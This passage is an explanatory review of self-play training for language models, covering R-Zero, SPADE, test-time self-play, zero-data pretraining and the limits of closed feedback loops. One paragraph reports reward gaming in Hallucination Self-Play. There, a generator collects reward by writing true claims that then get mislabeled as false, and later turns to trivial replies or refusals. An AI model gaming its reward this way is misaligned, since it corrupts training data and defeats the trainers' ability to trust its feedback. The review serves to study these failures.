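*R-Zero* (2025) extended the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language. It trained the setter and the solver as separate copies of one model. No interpreter can answer such questions, so R-Zero treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The setter's reward was highest when half of the solver's answers matched the most common one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks.

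Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have the setter write a whole interactive environment as a Python program, with its own rules, states and scoring. One generated environment might be a word puzzle that gives feedback after each guess. The setter also writes a hint, and its reward is

regret = solver's score with the hint − solver's score without it

If the solver scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.5 without, the setter earns 0.4. The setter earns nothing for an impossible environment, because the hint doesn't help, or for a trivial one, because the solver doesn't need it. This improves on counting failures, which doesn't distinguish a hard problem from a badly written one. But a game in which the solver guesses a random number, with the number as the hint, would have very high regret even though the solver would learn nothing from it.

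With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method with a fixed set of environments, across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Its setter reads documents from a large pretraining corpus before writing each environment, rather than relying on its own knowledge alone, and Liu and colleagues found this critical to success.

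### Practicing for one hard problem

Setter-solver training can also focus on a single problem, much as AlphaProof trained on variants of a hard olympiad problem. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (November 2026), Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues tried this on programming problems without checking any answers to the target problem.

The setter sees the target problem and writes easier problems related to it. One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. The setter first asked for the largest number that divides at least K members of the list. It then asked how many members each divisor divides, and finally asked for the largest suitable divisor of each member.

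For every practice problem, the setter writes a solution program before it writes the final question. Running the program gives the correct outputs, and the setter then words the question to fit what the program does. The setter's reward is

1 − 2 × | p − 1/2 |

which is 1 if the solver succeeds half of the time, 0.5 if it succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0 if it always succeeds or always fails.

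The experiment used Qwen3-8B and problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, that the model solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time. Without a checker to filter submissions, the method raised the share of correct ones by 35 percentage points. Most of the improvement came in the first ten training steps.

Self-play goes further than a majority vote, which can only make a model's most common answer more common. Voting did slightly better than self-play when the right answer was the model's most frequent one, but self-play did better when the right answer ranked second, and still had some success when it ranked third or lower. So the model learned something from the practice problems that changed its preferred answer to the target problem.

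The method barely helped with problems that the model initially solved in at most 10% of attempts. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that it makes a model more consistent at problems partly within its reach, and that finding solutions the model practically never produces remains an open problem. This fits the view that this kind of training mostly draws out existing ability, although it may make a model dependable at something it used to manage in one attempt out of five.

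### Pretraining without any human text

All these models began with knowledge from human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) instead started with two networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes small programs in a language with a handful of instructions. When run, each program produces a string of bytes, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict the next byte.

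Rewarding the generator for difficulty would fail, because random bytes are as difficult to predict as anything can be and contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that push the learner's weights along the line on which they have recently been moving. Leaving out a correction for the optimizer, the reward is

| gradient from this program's output · recent change in the weights |

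where the dot multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose the learner has two weights that have recently moved by (0.2, −0.1). An output with gradient (1, −0.5) earns 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. One with gradient (0.5, 1) pushes at right angles to the recent movement and earns 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The idea is that learnable patterns keep pushing the weights in a consistent direction, while noise pushes them every way and cancels out.

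The researchers then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and other real data. It had never trained on any of them, yet its predictions improved steadily with more self-play. The loss followed a power law

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. If α were 0.1, ten times the computing would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. For most kinds of data, the exponents were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. When a fixed random process wrote the programs, the loss fell much more slowly, so choosing programs to suit the learner made a real difference.

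A similar exponent means a similar rate of improvement, not a similar level of performance. Running random programs cannot reveal facts such as who was president in 2006. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose training settings, but not to update the weights. The result is still surprising because it shows that a model can learn patterns that help it predict human writing, such as repetition and nesting, before training on any.

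### Why the gains level off

Self-play on language usually improves a model for a few rounds and then stalls. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a method that trains on answers the model has labeled itself. By the third round, average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1 to 40.3 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores, which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the labels.

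R-Zero shows how such errors build up. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of its majority-vote labels were right in the first round but only 63% in the third. The setter's questions had become harder, as intended. But the setter gets the highest reward when only half of the solver's answers agree, and a vote that close is less likely to be right than a lopsided one. Without an outside check, rewarding the setter for challenging problems therefore also makes the labels less accurate.

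A setter can also collect its reward by corrupting the labels. In Hallucination Self-Play, a generator writes false claims about a document and a detector tries to catch them. The generator earns more when the detector usually misses the falsehood. Yang and colleagues found that the generator could earn a high reward by writing true claims, because the detector rightly let most of them pass. The detector's next training set then labeled those true claims as false. When the researchers added a check against known correct answers, the generator began to give trivial replies or refuse to answer, so they had to penalize those as well.

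The problems tend to become alike. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 questions each and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct kinds in a collection. Questions written without any examples scored 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. A collection of 175 human-written instructions scored 20.0, and questions that a model generated from an existing dataset scored 29.1. The experiment involved no training, but a setter that starts with a dozen kinds of question and earns rewards for a few of them will probably narrow further. One remedy is to use outside documents, as SPADE does.

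Better labels and more variety might not be enough. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) states a further condition in its title: each round has to give the model information that it doesn't already have and is able to learn. For a problem that the solver gets right with probability p, a pass or fail carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

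bits of information. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.81 bits at 0.25 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. A setter that keeps writing problems the solver has mastered produces more data and almost no information. The formula gives only an upper limit, because guessing the toss of a coin also yields 1 bit every time and never teaches anyone to guess better.

Self-play can teach a model something new even though both players start with the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues say that self-play without outside material can't pose challenges beyond the model's own knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and learned to play in ways no person had taught it. In information theory, the consequences of the rules are already present in the rules. But a player has to do an enormous amount of computing to find them, and self-play is one way to do that computing.

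The argument is therefore much stronger for facts about the world than for the consequences of known rules. A model with an interpreter can keep discovering what programs do, and one with a proof checker can keep discovering what follows from axioms. Neither can learn through self-play how a new drug affects the liver. R-Zero replaces the interpreter with a vote among the model's own answers, so it also can't detect when most of those answers are wrong.

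Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind draws a more hopeful conclusion in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it has enough capacity, its experience is broad enough, and its feedback is informative and agrees with what an outside observer wants. Language suits such a system because a model's output can serve as its next input. Schaul thinks learning this way could take a model far beyond its initial data, limited only by time and by the risk that the feedback drifts from what people want. To supply the feedback, he proposes many language games, each with its own scoring rule.

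Sutton's objection to synthetic data, that the world is far more complex than any simulator, applies to the second condition. A closed system can generate endless variations on what it contains, but it has no way to detect which parts of the world it has left out. Schaul could reply that the model has already learned a great deal about the world from pretraining. That may be enough for mathematics, but where the open questions are about facts nobody has recorded, the model would still need experiments.

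The first condition has caused more trouble in practice. R-Zero's labels got worse as training went on, and the detector in Hallucination Self-Play needed correct answers from outside to stay reliable. Schaul explains what a closed system would need to keep improving, but not how to keep the feedback accurate for a business plan or a poem. Each new language game also needs a person or model to write a scoring rule that can't be exploited.

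### Language models and human opponents

None of these experiments took a language model past the level of a named group of people through self-play. SPIN, SPIRAL, Absolute Zero, R-Zero, SPADE and test-time self-play all measured their gains against other models or training methods. The negotiation experiment used people as partners for a model that could barely finish a game at the start.

AlphaProof did outscore most olympiad contestants, but it had no opponent, and its practice on problem variants was only one part of its training.

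The nearest case is Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Self-play trained the part that chose its moves, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. The language model that wrote its messages learned by imitating human players rather than through self-play.

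The network and the training algorithm don't seem to be the obstacle. The program that beat the two best Generals.io players is a transformer, like most language models, and it learned only from wins and losses, using an ordinary policy-gradient method.
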